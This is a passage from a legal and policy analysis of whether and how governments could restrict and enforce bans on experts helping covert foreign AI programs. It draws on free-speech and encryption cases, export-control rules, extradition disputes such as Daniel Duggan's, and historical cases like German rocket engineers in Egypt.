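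*Chiles* also has limits. Colorado's law allowed counsellors to express one view and punished them for expressing the other, but an AI rule would not need to favour a view. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards*, a commentary critical of the ruling, notes that Justice Gorsuch claimed to limit the decision to treatments consisting only of speech. An engineer who writes code, runs experiments and operates a cluster of chips does much more than talk. The hardest case for the government would be a consultant who only answers questions by video call.

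An adviser's location might also matter. When the Justice Department reviewed the question in 1981, the Supreme Court had not settled how far the First Amendment protects Americans travelling abroad. If the protection is weaker there, an adviser who has moved to Singapore would have a weaker defence than one who stays in Boston.

### Could Congress ban publishing or teaching?

A court would be much more likely to strike down a ban on publishing general training methods or teaching them in an open course. The speaker has no foreign client, the audience includes people with harmless purposes, and the ban would suppress the information for everyone.

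The Justice Department reached much the same conclusion about draft Commerce Department rules that covered "information and know-how of any kind" useful for making listed goods. The rules would have required a licence to share the results of applied research with foreigners, or to include such research in university teaching. In the department's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (1981), Olson predicted that courts would not require a professor to get a licence before telling foreign students something useful for overhauling computer chips. He thought courts could uphold licensing only for exports very likely to cause grave harm, such as giving an adversary data with direct military uses.

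The government's best precedent for suppressing publication is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). The magazine planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified files, but the Atomic Energy Act's born-secret doctrine covers information about nuclear weapon design even when a private citizen works it out alone. The Act lets the government seek a court order to stop anyone from disclosing such information if they have reason to believe it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

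The magazine's editors argued that any diligent reader could find the material in public sources, according to the ruling, as reproduced on the site Issues in Internet Law. The judge blocked publication anyway. He doubted that the article was a complete recipe, but thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a bomb sooner. An experienced AI researcher helps a foreign program in the same way. The judge weighed the loss of press freedom against the possibility of thermonuclear war, and decided that a mistaken ruling for the magazine would be worse than a mistaken ruling against it.

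That September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the Supreme Court therefore never had the chance to rule on the born-secret doctrine. One trial judge's preliminary order about hydrogen bombs is weak support for a ban on AI papers. The government would have to show that a particular method threatened a comparable disaster, although the same method might also make a medical model cheaper to train.

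### The encryption cases

The closest technical comparison is encryption, which American rules once treated as a munition. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be protected expression. It found that the licensing rules, which the Commerce Department had since taken over, were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they gave officials too much discretion without enough safeguards for applicants.

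The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, and in January 2000 the government relaxed its rules. The larger group never decided the constitutional question.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing code but required a licence for the same code in electronic form. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to the trial court to consider new export rules and did not decide whether national security could justify a restriction.

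Bernstein and Junger both wanted to address the public, so their cases would help a researcher who wanted to post a training program online. The cases do not protect an engineer who privately adapts code for a foreign client.

### Other ways to restrict publication

Congress could punish harmful disclosures afterwards instead of requiring a licence. Olson thought this could cover "a far broader range of conduct", such as exports by someone who knows or intends that the result will harm national security. He suggested that people be allowed, but not required, to ask officials for advice. For AI, this would leave professors free to teach, but it would do little to stop a secret method from spreading, because any prosecution would come after the method was published.

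A treaty would not remove the constitutional limits. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), four justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can free Congress from the Constitution, and that remains the accepted view. The United States could apply the teaching and publishing ban in MIRI's draft treaty to its own laboratories, but might be unable to impose it on a private university.

Limits on speech are easier to defend in court when the speaker agreed to them in a contract. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the Vietnam War without the agency review he had promised when he was hired. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from the book, even though the government did not claim that it contained classified information. A joint AI project could require its staff to accept similar reviews. It is less clear whether the government could make private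 firms impose them.

### Published and fundamental research

Most researchers rely on exemptions in the regulations and never need to go to court. The exemptions for fundamental research reflect National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in September 1985 after a long dispute over Soviet access to American university science. The directive says that the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and that the government should classify the work if national security requires control.

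NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. The directive is executive policy, so statutes override it, and a president could replace it without Congress's approval.

The EAR's fundamental-research exclusion can cover a company laboratory if its researchers intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions on doing so, while ITAR's exclusion covers only accredited universities in the United States.

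If someone else publishes a laboratory's secret training method, the EAR generally stop controlling the published information. Their definition of "published" depends on whether the public can get the information without restrictions on passing it on, not on whether the person who posted it had the right to. The laboratory could sue the leaker, and prosecutors might bring charges, but other Americans could then send the document to Shenzhen without an export licence. A former employee could still help the recipients by confirming that the document was genuine and explaining which steps it left out. A person control could cover that help.

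Congress does not have to exempt public information from every export control. In *United States of America v. George Macarthur Posey* (1989), a businessman had obtained unclassified military aircraft manuals through the Freedom of Information Act and arranged to sell them to South Africa. During his trial, prosecutors dropped the arms-export charge over those manuals after a former official testified that such releases counted as public. He was still convicted under a separate anti-apartheid law, which had no exemption for public information. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction, reasoning that information that is harmless at home can be dangerous abroad. It also thought that barring the government from restricting such exports would be worse for free speech, since the government might then have to remove the same material from American libraries.

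### Informational materials

The Berman amendment, a statute Congress passed in 1988, stops the president from using emergency sanctions powers to restrict trade in "informational materials" such as books, films and recordings. Congress widened it in 1994 to cover materials in any format. Some export controls and the espionage laws still apply to these materials.

The Treasury generally interprets the protection as covering finished works but not services that create or improve them. In 2003 it told the IEEE, an engineers' association, that editing papers by Iranian authors could require a licence, but it withdrew that position the next year. Under the Treasury's approach, an American could usually send a sanctioned AI company an existing textbook, but could not write it a custom manual for fixing its training run.

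The Berman amendment limits only the sanctions statutes. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay about the June 2026 order on model access, notes that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) rest on a different law without this limit. The EAR do exempt published information, but officials could narrow that exemption by regulation, subject to the First Amendment. Drafters of an AI rule could therefore avoid the Berman amendment by using export-control law, and would probably have to if they wanted to cover written advice.

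### Vague rules

A criminal law must also give people fair notice of what it forbids. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, lower courts had found terms such as "training" and "expert advice or assistance" too vague. The Supreme Court held that they were clear enough as applied to what the plaintiffs planned to do, because an ordinary person would understand that lessons in using international law teach a "specific skill" rather than just "general knowledge". By that standard, showing a laboratory how to repair its training run is clearly assistance, while an introductory lecture on neural networks probably is not.

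Limits on research topics are harder to defend. Olson thought the line between basic and applied research was too thin to justify requiring a licence in every context. Words such as "significantly" and "dramatically" in MIRI's draft would be open to the same objection if Congress copied them into a criminal statute. A numerical computing limit gives clearer notice, provided the helper knows the size of the run. A vagueness challenge is also harder to win if prosecutors must prove that the helper knew her conduct was unlawful, as the court required in Roth's case.

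Officials cannot fix a vague rule by deciding privately what it means. In 2009 the Seventh Circuit threw out the conviction of a man who had tried to export riflescopes to Indonesia. The State Department had decided that the scopes were military equipment but had not published that decision. Crowell & Moring's *DDTC's Failure to Disclose Publicly That Particular Riflescope Was Manufactured* quotes the judges' warning about "secret law". An AI office could publish its list of restricted programs and jobs and write to the people affected, but it could not expect a court to convict a researcher for helping a laboratory that appeared only on an internal list.

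## How are such rules enforced against someone abroad?

Even if courts upheld a ban on helping foreign AI programs, the government would still have to enforce it against people living abroad. No government appears to have tried this with frontier AI. The best comparison is with former Western military pilots accused of training Chinese pilots, because the Western pilots were valuable mainly for their skill and experience.

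The longest of these cases concerns Daniel Duggan, who left the US Marines, moved to Australia in 2002 and later became a citizen there. American prosecutors accuse him of training Chinese military pilots in South Africa between 2009 and 2012, including in aircraft carrier landings. He denies breaking the law. Australian police arrested him in October 2022, and he was still in prison in Sydney in early December 2026.

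### How the authorities find out

Investigators noticed Duggan because of emails to Su Bin, a Chinese recruiter, according to Noovo Info's *L’Australie bloque l’extradition d’un ancien Marine vers les États-Unis* (2026). In 2016 an American court sentenced Su to nearly four years in prison for conspiring to hack defence contractors.

Prosecutors say Gerald Brown, a former US Air Force fighter instructor, later found work through the same man. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Air Force Pilot Arrested for Providing Defense Services* (2026), an associate began negotiating Brown's contract with Su in August 2023. Brown allegedly listed "Instructor Fighter Pilot" as his objective on his résumé, moved to China that December, and answered questions about the US Air Force for three hours on his first day there.

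A covert AI program would also need someone to find experts and negotiate their pay, and investigators could identify many of those experts from one recruiter's messages. But Brown was dealing with a man the United States had already convicted. An AI researcher hired through a former colleague on a private messaging service would be harder to find.

Some violations are easy to detect because the people involved disclose them. Virgil Griffith, an American researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a large blockchain network, asked the State Department for permission to attend a cryptocurrency conference in North Korea. The department refused, but he went anyway in April 2019, posted a picture of his visa online and later discussed the trip with the FBI. Journalists learned much of the Project Raven story from a whistleblower.

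Employers rarely volunteer information to the authorities. American officials accuse the Test Flying Academy of South Africa, a flying school, of supplying Western instructors to China's armed forces. The school says US agencies offered it inducements in 2013 to share information on its clients, and Europe Sun reports that it refused. The school says it has always obeyed the law where it operates.

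### Getting evidence from another country

American investigators usually request evidence from another country through a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which each country gathers evidence for the other's criminal cases. These requests often take months. China has such a treaty with the United States, but a 2018 Chinese law forbids people in China from giving evidence to foreign criminal investigators without official approval.

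Prosecutors depend heavily on evidence they can get in the United States. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American email or cloud company must hand over data it controls in response to a valid warrant, even if it stores the data abroad. Banks have records of payments, and airlines have records of trips. Border officers can also search the phones of travellers entering the country.

This evidence may prove that someone worked for a foreign laboratory without showing what they did there. In Brown's case, the alleged messages described the job, but an AI consultant's contract might mention only "software services", and a video call might leave no recording. Prosecutors would find it easier to prove a violation of a rule based on the employer or project than of one that requires them to reconstruct the advice.

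### What prosecutors charge, and when

American prosecutors can ask a grand jury to indict someone in secret and keep the indictment sealed until an arrest. A grand jury in Washington indicted Duggan in September 2017, but the public learned of it only after his arrest five years later. Suspects who don't know they have been charged have no reason to avoid countries that might arrest them. But a sealed indictment cannot deter anyone else.

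Prosecutors have five years to bring charges for most federal crimes. The conduct alleged against Duggan ended in November 2012, and they indicted him about two months before the limit expired. In 2024, Congress extended the limit to ten years for violations of the main sanctions law. An AI law would probably need a similar period, since officials might learn about a secret job long after it ended.

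Duggan faces one count of conspiracy, two of violating the Arms Export Control Act and one of conspiring to launder money. The first carries up to five years in prison and each of the others up to 20. The money-laundering charge makes the case look more like an ordinary criminal one, and foreign courts recognise such charges more readily than charges of breaking American export rules.

Federal rules require the defendant to be present when a trial begins. Prosecutors can therefore indict someone who is abroad, but they cannot try or convict that person until the government has custody.

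### Extradition and dual criminality

Extradition is the formal handover of a suspect or convicted person from one country to another. The United States has extradition treaties with more than 100 countries. Most require dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both countries, though the two laws can differ in name and wording.

Duggan's lawyers argued that he could be extradited only if his alleged conduct was a crime in Australia when it happened. Australia had relied on offences that came into force in June 2018, more than five years after the alleged training ended. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Duggan v Attorney General of Australia* (2026), Justice Stellios rejected the argument. He found that the treaty requires dual criminality but does not require both laws to have existed at the time of the conduct. Under Australia's extradition statute, the test is whether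 the conduct would have been a crime there when the extradition request arrived in December 2022.

Critics call this retrospective punishment. Michael West Media, an Australian outlet, argued in a commentary supporting Duggan that the alleged acts were not crimes in Australia. Government advisers had also pointed to two older offences, but the Attorney-General did not rely on them in this case, so the judge did not decide whether they applied.

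The ruling could help a government enforce an AI rule. Suppose the United States bans its citizens from helping covert programs in 2027, and Australia passes a matching law in 2029. On this reading, Australia could extradite an American for help given in 2028. The American ban would still have to predate the help, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

A second problem arises when the help takes place entirely outside the United States, as in three of Duggan's four alleged offences. The treaty then obliges Australia to extradite if its own laws would punish an offence committed outside Australia in similar circumstances. If they would not, its government may choose whether to extradite. Australian officials concluded that their laws did apply to citizens abroad, so the treaty required them to hand him over if the other conditions were met.

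British courts apply a similar test. In *El-Khouri* (2025), the UK Supreme Court refused to extradite a London trader accused of insider dealing under American law. Almost all his conduct had taken place outside the United States, and the court found that British law would not have punished equivalent conduct outside Britain. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *The UK Refusal to Extradite El-Khouri to the US* argues that the decision conflicts with the one against Duggan. The two decisions differ less than that suggests, because the Australian offences covered conduct abroad and the British ones did not. Governments that want to extradite each other's AI researchers would therefore need laws that apply to their own people abroad.

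A country can refuse to extradite someone whose alleged conduct is not an extraditable crime under its own law, but that person may still be arrested while travelling elsewhere. In 2012 Singapore's High Court refused on this ground to extradite Lim Yong Nam, a Singaporean accused of helping to send American radio parts to Iran. Two years later Indonesian police detained him while he was travelling. Indonesia sent him to the United States in 2016, although the two countries had no extradition treaty, and he received 40 months in prison. His case concerned goods, but a researcher accused of giving illegal help could also be arrested and sent for trial after leaving a country that had refused extradition.

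### Political offences, military offences and missing treaties

Most American extradition treaties exclude political offences. Courts have traditionally taken these to include crimes directed only against the state, such as treason and espionage, and sometimes ordinary crimes committed as part of an uprising. A researcher who helped a foreign government might claim that the charge was political. Prosecutors have a better chance of winning extradition for an export offence than for espionage, especially if the researcher worked for money.

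The exception for military offences is narrower. It usually covers breaches of military discipline, such as desertion, that are not ordinary crimes. A civilian who trains a foreign army would not normally qualify, nor would an AI researcher who improves its software.

A treaty on frontier AI could address in advance both the exception for political offences and the lack of extradition agreements between some countries. The UN convention against terrorist bombings, adopted in 1997, forbids members to treat the crimes it covers as political offences for extradition. A member that does not extradite a suspect must send the case to its own prosecutors. An AI treaty with similar clauses would leave suspects fewer safe places among its members but would not bind countries that refused to join.

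The United States has no extradition treaty with China, Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. Some countries that do have treaties, including France, Germany and Brazil, will not extradite their own citizens but may prosecute them at home. In July 2026 French authorities charged Pierre-Henri Chuet, a former navy fighter pilot, with offences including collusion with a foreign power. An investigating judge released him under supervision, according to Intelligence Online's *Un ex-pilote de chasse mis en examen* (2026).

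The French news site Mediapart reported that Chuet had travelled to China several times from 2018, while still in the navy, and given seminars to the military. In one, he explained a satellite-guided precision landing system. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, relaying the French reports, said he earned more than €20,000 for four days' work. He denies acting illegally or revealing secrets. France could investigate him at home without extradition, but the charges came about eight years after his first reported trip.

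### How long Duggan's extradition has taken

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | American grand jury indicts Duggan |
| 31 August 2022 | United States asks Australia to arrest him |
| 21 October 2022 | Australian police arrest him |
| 9 December 2022 | United States formally requests extradition |
| 24 May 2024 | Magistrate finds him eligible for extradition |
| 19 December 2024 | Attorney-General approves his surrender |
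| 16 April 2026 | Federal Court dismisses his challenge |
| 4 December 2026 | Federal judge halts his surrender |

Arresting Duggan was straightforward because he had returned to Australia. The Star's *Former US Marine pilot loses appeal against extradition from Australia* (2026) reports that he had lived in China since 2014, while Noovo Info gives 2013. Police arrested him shortly after his return, at a supermarket in rural New South Wales, according to AAP, Australia's national news agency.

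On 4 December 2026, the authorities took Duggan from prison to Sydney airport to hand him over. A legal challenge stopped the transfer at the last minute, and they returned him to prison. The judge barred the Attorney-General from surrendering him before 5 p.m. on 11 December, when the court was due to consider the case again. Noovo Info, citing an unnamed source, reports that Duggan now argues his extradition is invalid because Australia missed a 60-day legal deadline for removing him.

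More than nine years after Duggan's indictment, no American court has tried the case, so prosecution is a slow and uncertain punishment for helping a foreign program. But he has been in custody since his arrest, so he could not have continued working as an instructor during the legal proceedings. For AI, stopping the work immediately could matter more than the eventual sentence, though an arrest would come too late if the researcher had already passed on the most useful knowledge.

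### Waiting for someone to travel

The government does not need to extradite a suspect who comes to the United States. Brown stayed in China for just over two years and returned in early February 2026. Federal agents arrested him in Indiana on 25 February and charged him with providing and conspiring to provide defense services without permission. He has pleaded not guilty and could face six to eight years in prison, according to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster.

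Griffith was living in Singapore, but he flew to Los Angeles seven months after his talk, and federal agents arrested him at the airport. In 2021 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate American sanctions on North Korea. The judge sentenced him in April 2022 to 63 months in prison and fined him $100,000. In 2024 the judge cut the sentence to 56 months after a change in the federal sentencing guidelines, and Griffith left prison in 2025.

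Griffith argued that his talk contained information anyone could find online. Prosecutors said he had provided a service by explaining how North Korea could use cryptocurrency to evade sanctions. He pleaded guilty before a jury could decide who was right. Even so, his case is the closest known to a prosecution for a technical talk abroad, and the government did not need Singapore's help to arrest him.

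Many AI researchers have reasons to visit the United States, including family, conferences and property. Someone who plans to stay abroad for good, or who is warned about an indictment, may give up those visits. Changing planes in an allied country is also risky, because police there can arrest the passenger.

### Passports and subpoenas

The State Department can revoke an American's passport, which makes travel difficult and may leave the person without permission to stay in the host country. The leading case is *Haig v. Agee* (1981). Philip Agee, a former CIA officer living in West Germany, was campaigning to expose the agency's officers. The Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the department could revoke his passport because his activities abroad were likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy. The department can also revoke the passport of someone wanted on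 a federal felony warrant.

Revoking a passport does not always stop someone from travelling. Agee lost in court but later travelled on documents from Grenada and Nicaragua. Revocation can also leave a person stranded in a hostile country. In 2013 the State Department revoked the passport of Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret documents on American surveillance. He got as far as Moscow and has lived in Russia ever since. If officials did the same to an AI researcher visiting a rival country, she might become dependent on the government they wanted to stop her from helping.

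Under section 1783 of the federal judicial code, American courts can also order U.S. citizens and residents who are abroad to testify or produce documents if this is necessary in the interest of justice. Anyone who refuses can be fined up to $100,000, and the court can seize their property in the United States to pay the fine.

The Supreme Court upheld an earlier version of this law in 1932. Harry Blackmer, an oil executive living in France, had ignored two subpoenas to testify about a corruption scandal. A court fined him $60,000, but he still did not come home to testify. The subpoena power is more useful against witnesses than suspects, because the Constitution protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves. Prosecutors might use it to question an American who had shared an office with a suspect, but not to make the suspect explain her own work.

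### Economic pressure

The State Department can debar people from business that involves arms exports, as it did in the Project Raven case. Debarment matters to a defence engineer but would barely affect someone who trains commercial language models.

A denial order from the Commerce Department could hurt an AI researcher more. It bars her from taking part in transactions involving American goods, software or technology covered by the export regulations, and bars others from supplying her with them. A foreign laboratory that used American chips would therefore take a legal risk by letting her run them. Commerce can issue a temporary order before a conviction to prevent an imminent violation, and can deny export privileges for up to ten years after certain convictions. These orders might not deter a program that relied on smuggled or locally made chips.

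Treasury sanctions can freeze assets and cut someone off from American banks and companies. The main sanctions statute targets property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, so it is better suited to a foreign employer than to an American employee. Prosecutors can separately ask a court to confiscate the proceeds of a crime. If a suspect deliberately stays abroad to avoid prosecution, the court may refuse to let them contest it. This threatens a researcher with a house in California much more than one who has moved all her savings abroad.

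The US government sanctioned the South African flying school in 2023. Sanctions can make an employer's bank, suppliers and other customers reconsider doing business with it. They may work faster than a prosecution, as the chip companies' withdrawal from Chinese factories in 2022 suggests. But the school had reportedly recruited pilots for years before the sanctions. Europe Sun, citing the Daily Mail, reports that at least 18 British pilots had trained Chinese forces and that some recruits received packages worth $330,000. Britain had long been unable to act because of a gap in its national security law, which it has since closed.

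### Two people who stayed out of reach

Bobby Fischer, the American chess champion, broke a U.S. ban on services to Yugoslavia in 1992 by playing a paid match there. The Treasury had warned him in writing that the match would violate sanctions, and he spat on the letter in front of reporters. He won more than $3 million. A grand jury indicted him that December, but he never returned to the United States.

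Japan detained him in July 2004 when he tried to leave on a passport the State Department had revoked. He spent about eight months in detention until Iceland granted him citizenship and Japan let him go there. He died in Iceland in 2008 without standing trial. A country that wanted an AI researcher's help could likewise give her citizenship and a passport.

Monica Witt's case is a clearer failure because the government considered her knowledge dangerous. Witt, a former US Air Force counterintelligence specialist, moved to Iran in 2013. In 2019, American prosecutors announced charges against her for conspiring to give Iran defence secrets, and said she had helped its intelligence services target her former colleagues. There is no public sign that she has been arrested. Iran has no extradition treaty with the United States and no obvious reason to give her up. The indictment limits where she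 can travel, but it did not stop the alleged help.

### How often the accused end up in custody

| Person | Alleged help | Route to custody | Time before arrest | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Duggan | Training Chinese pilots | Lived in an allied country | Five years after indictment | In an Australian prison, fighting extradition |
| Gerald Brown | Training Chinese pilots | Returned to the US | About two years after moving to China | Pleaded not guilty |
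| Pierre-Henri Chuet | Seminars for China's military | Charged at home in France | About eight years after his first reported trip | Charged, then released under supervision |
| Virgil Griffith | Cryptocurrency talk in North Korea | Travelled to the US | Seven months after the talk | Served a prison sentence |
| Bobby Fischer | Chess match in Yugoslavia | Stopped while travelling in Japan | Nearly 12 years after the match | Released to Iceland and never tried |
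| Monica Witt | Intelligence help to Iran | None | No known arrest | Still wanted |

Allen Ho, the nuclear consultant, and the three Raven defendants bring the total to ten. Six of the ten spent time in custody: Ho, Duggan, Brown, Chuet, Griffith and Fischer. Each of the six had travelled, had returned, or was living at home or in an allied country. The Raven defendants settled their cases, and Witt remained in Iran. No government that wanted their help handed any of the ten over.

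These ten are not a fair sample of people who give such help. Prosecutors publicise arrests, while the count leaves out sealed indictments, the British pilots who were never charged, and anyone the authorities never found. The true share who end up in custody is therefore probably well below 60 percent. The cases also mix military training, espionage, sanctions and nuclear work, so the figure cannot predict what would happen to AI researchers.

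### What giving up citizenship changes

An American can renounce citizenship by signing an oath before a US consular officer abroad. This normally ends their status as a US person if they live outside the United States. A rule that covers only US persons then stops applying to their future work abroad, as happened with Daniel Gericke in Project Raven.

Renouncing citizenship does not erase earlier crimes. If an engineer spends a year illegally helping a covert program and then becomes a citizen of the host country, American prosecutors can still charge her for that year. Item controls still apply to any controlled American technology she passes on, but they may not cover advice based only on her general skill.

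The date when someone gave up citizenship can become part of the dispute. Duggan's lawyers have said that he became Australian in January 2012 and renounced his American citizenship in Beijing in 2016, with a certificate backdated to 2012. The charges start in November 2009, and most of the period they cover came before 2012. Michael West Media's claim that his Australian citizenship put him outside American jurisdiction therefore fails for those years. His citizenship might matter for the last months of the charges.

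Taking a second nationality does not always end the first. Marc Rich, an oil trader, fled to Switzerland in 1983 before a grand jury indicted him for tax evasion and illegal trade with Iran. He said he had stopped being American when he became a Spanish citizen. A federal appeals court disagreed in 1991, partly because he had continued to use his American passport. Switzerland had refused to extradite him, and President Clinton pardoned him in 2001.

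A restriction based on someone's past job, like the one on former intelligence staff, could be written to continue to apply after the person changes nationality. The government could no longer rely on citizenship to justify the restriction, so it would have to cite the threat to its security and the employee's earlier agreement.

Permanent residents can end their legal ties to the United States more easily than citizens can. They can surrender a green card by filing a form, and they usually already have another nationality. If a former resident returns to China, the United States has no passport to revoke, and Chinese law forbids extraditing Chinese citizens. Section 1783 does not cover former residents who are not American nationals. The status of someone who moves away without filing the form may be less certain, because permanent residence does not automatically end when a person leaves.

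American prosecutors can still charge foreigners over American goods. The US Department of Justice's *Two Foreign Nationals Indicted for Plot to Silence U.S. Dissident* describes charges, including smuggling and arms-export violations, against John Miller, a British citizen and US permanent resident. The arms-export charges did not depend on his permanent residence because they concerned American military technology. Prosecutors probably could not bring such charges against a former permanent resident in Shanghai who shared only general skills.

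## Would such controls stop help to a covert program?

A ban on technical assistance works only if whoever enforces it does not want the program to succeed. Its value against a covert AI program therefore depends on who runs the program. That could be a hostile state that secretly recruits foreign experts, a small private group, or the expert's own government.

### Who runs the program

A government can deter an expert from going to work for a hostile state and arrest her if she comes back, but it can do little while she is there, because the host wants to protect her. The main effect of the ban is that fewer people are willing to go, and those who still go ask for more money.

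A private group has no government to protect it. If it works in a country that has joined the agreement, the local police can arrest its staff and seize its chips. But the best-known American rules, Part 810 and ITAR, only cover help given to foreign activities or foreign persons, so they would miss some of these groups. An American who advised a secret laboratory in Nevada staffed by other Americans would not be providing a defense service under ITAR. A rule against covert programs would have to cover help to any unauthorised program, at home as well as abroad.

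Legal controls on individuals do least when the expert's own government runs the program, because the state that should prosecute her also employs her. It can license her work or decline to prosecute her. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, which obliged it to prevent the development of such weapons on its territory. It then expanded a secret biological weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. The program's scientists had nothing to fear from Soviet prosecutors as long as they kept working. Western governments learned a great deal about the program from people who left, such as Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected to Britain in 1989.

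Other countries could still forbid their citizens to join such a program. That would hardly slow the United States or China, which have plenty of AI researchers of their own, but it might slow a smaller state that needed to hire abroad.

### German engineers in Egypt

The best-documented case of a state hiring foreign weapons experts is Egypt's, which began in 1958 with advertisements for specialists in West German and Austrian newspapers. President Gamal Abdel Nasser wanted jets and rockets to use against Israel. The historian Riegler (2014), in *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und „Todesstrahlen“*, reports that an arms dealer's companies recruited up to 600 people. Most worked on aircraft, and no more than 20 Germans worked on the rockets.

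Wolfgang Pilz, who led the rocket team, later described the job as a teaching assignment in which Egyptian engineers did the practical work and the Germans checked it and helped where necessary. He also said the purpose was civilian, but Israeli intelligence obtained a 1962 letter in which he ordered parts for 900 rockets.

In 1962 the West German government told its embassies that it had no legal means of stopping citizens from signing private contracts with foreign firms. A law already banned the manufacture of certain weapons inside the country, and members of parliament considered extending it to Germans abroad. They dropped the plan in May 1963, and leading members doubted that such a law would be effective, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Bonn Drops Plans to Deter German Scientists from Working for Egypt* (1963).

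The government then considered changing the passport law. The cabinet rejected the change in the spring of 1964 but agreed that autumn to reconsider it, as JTA's *Hit Erhard's Delay in Taking Stand on Nazi Scientists in Egypt* describes. Riegler concludes that the attempts at legislation failed.

Officials held back partly because they thought the constitution protected the right to work abroad. The foreign ministry also feared that Arab governments would retaliate by recognising East Germany. Officials expected Nasser to bring in Soviet-bloc experts to replace any Germans who left, so they thought a ban would strengthen Moscow without stopping the rockets.

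The same argument about replacements applies to AI. A ban achieves little if a covert program can hire an equally good researcher from a country without a ban. It can even help the program if it removes mediocre people and better ones replace them. In 1965 Israeli officials privately told Austrian diplomats that the Austrian engine designer Ferdinand Brandner and his team were less valuable than the Israelis had thought, and that Nasser might find a better team if they left.

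### What ended the German help

Pressure through an employer had some effect. Many of the rocket experts came from a research institute in Stuttgart that the West German transport ministry subsidised. When the minister demanded that the institute dismiss everyone involved with Egypt, its founder, Eugen Sänger, gave up his work for Egypt, but the others moved to Cairo permanently.

Offering the scientists jobs at home seems to have worked better. In March 1963 a senior official, Hans Globke, suggested finding them other work, since legislation was hardly possible. West Germany was expanding a rocket test site and joining a European launcher program, and both offered good pay. About 100 scientists left Egypt in a wave that began in the spring of 1964. Seven of the rocket experts followed Sänger home, and Pilz left in 1965.

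It is hard to say how much of this the jobs explain, because Egypt had also stopped paying some salaries and relations between Cairo and Bonn were collapsing. Israel's intelligence service, the Mossad, was running a campaign of sabotage and intimidation. Heinz Krug, who bought parts for the rocket team, disappeared in 1962. The next year, Swiss police arrested an Israeli agent and an Austrian informant who had threatened a scientist's daughter. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles* quotes the journalist Ronen Bergman, who writes that nearly all the scientists accepted German job offers, "perhaps in fear for their lives".

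Foreign experts also kept working in the factories after the departures. According to JTA's *Number of German Rocket Experts Reported Increasing in Egypt*, more than 120 new German technicians and engineers arrived in the months after a group left at the end of 1964. This was a press report from Cairo, but it fits the officials' fear that Egypt would find replacements. The last foreign rocket experts were still preparing to leave in June 1967.

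None of the German-designed missiles became operational, according to Wisconsin Project's *Egypt’s Missile Efforts Succeed with Help from North Korea*, which blames guidance problems and bad management. Riegler attributes the failure mainly to Egypt's lack of a precision industry, and less to the Mossad. Egypt had the know-how but could not make the parts. A covert AI program that already had its chips would not have this problem, so a few experts could help it more than foreign experts helped Nasser.

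West Germany passed a rule in 1990, after parliament had dropped the first one 27 years earlier. The German Bundestag's *Aufhebbare Achte Verordnung zur Änderung der Außenwirtschaftsverordnung* (1990) required a licence for help with guided missiles abroad if the missiles could carry weapons of war. It applied to residents and to Germans who had settled in other countries, but exempted work in most allied countries. Offenders faced fines of up to a million marks or, in some cases, criminal charges.

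The government wanted to stop people from passing on technical knowledge for these projects in any form, including knowledge they had until then been free to share. It explained that German technicians had badly damaged the country's foreign relations by working on missile projects in Egypt, Argentina and Iraq. If governments wait for a scandal before they control AI know-how, the harm could go far beyond damaged foreign relations.

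### Vyacheslav Danilenko and Iran

Danilenko's case shows how hard it can be to tell what an expert is helping with. He spent about thirty years at Chelyabinsk-70, a Soviet nuclear weapons institute, before leaving in 1989, and he worked in Iran from 1996 to 2002. He specialized in nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds that form when explosives compress carbon. The timing and measurement of such explosions also matter in a nuclear bomb.

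In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported "strong indications" that a foreign expert's work had helped Iran develop a system for setting off high explosives and equipment to monitor the tests (quoted in Albright, Brannan and colleagues, *Iran’s Work and Foreign Assistance on a Multipoint Initiation System*, 2011). The agency did not name the expert, but diplomats identified him as Danilenko. UN officials and Western diplomats told the Washington Post that foreign scientists like him had let Iran skip problems that might have taken years to solve (Warrick, *Russian Scientist's Aid to Iran Offers Peek at Nuclear Program*).

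Danilenko denied helping with a nuclear program, according to The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011). Global Issues' *IAEA's 'Soviet Nuclear Scientist' Never Worked on Weapons* (2011) argues that he researched only nanodiamonds throughout his career. Gorwitz disputes this in *Vyacheslav Danilenko*, citing published work that he believes ties Danilenko to explosive systems for Soviet nuclear weapons. Both sides could be partly right, because Danilenko could have taught the Iranians a civilian technique that they also used for weapons research.

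No government is publicly known to have charged him. Russia passed its main export-control law in 1999, when he had already been in Iran for about three years. The UN Security Council did not call on states to prevent specialised teaching of Iranians until 2006, four years after he left. Public accounts do not establish why he left, so there is no basis for crediting his departure to a legal control.

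Prosecutors would have struggled even under a strong law, because they would have had to prove that he knew what the explosives were for. A covert AI program could likewise tell a visiting expert that it was training a model for drug discovery.

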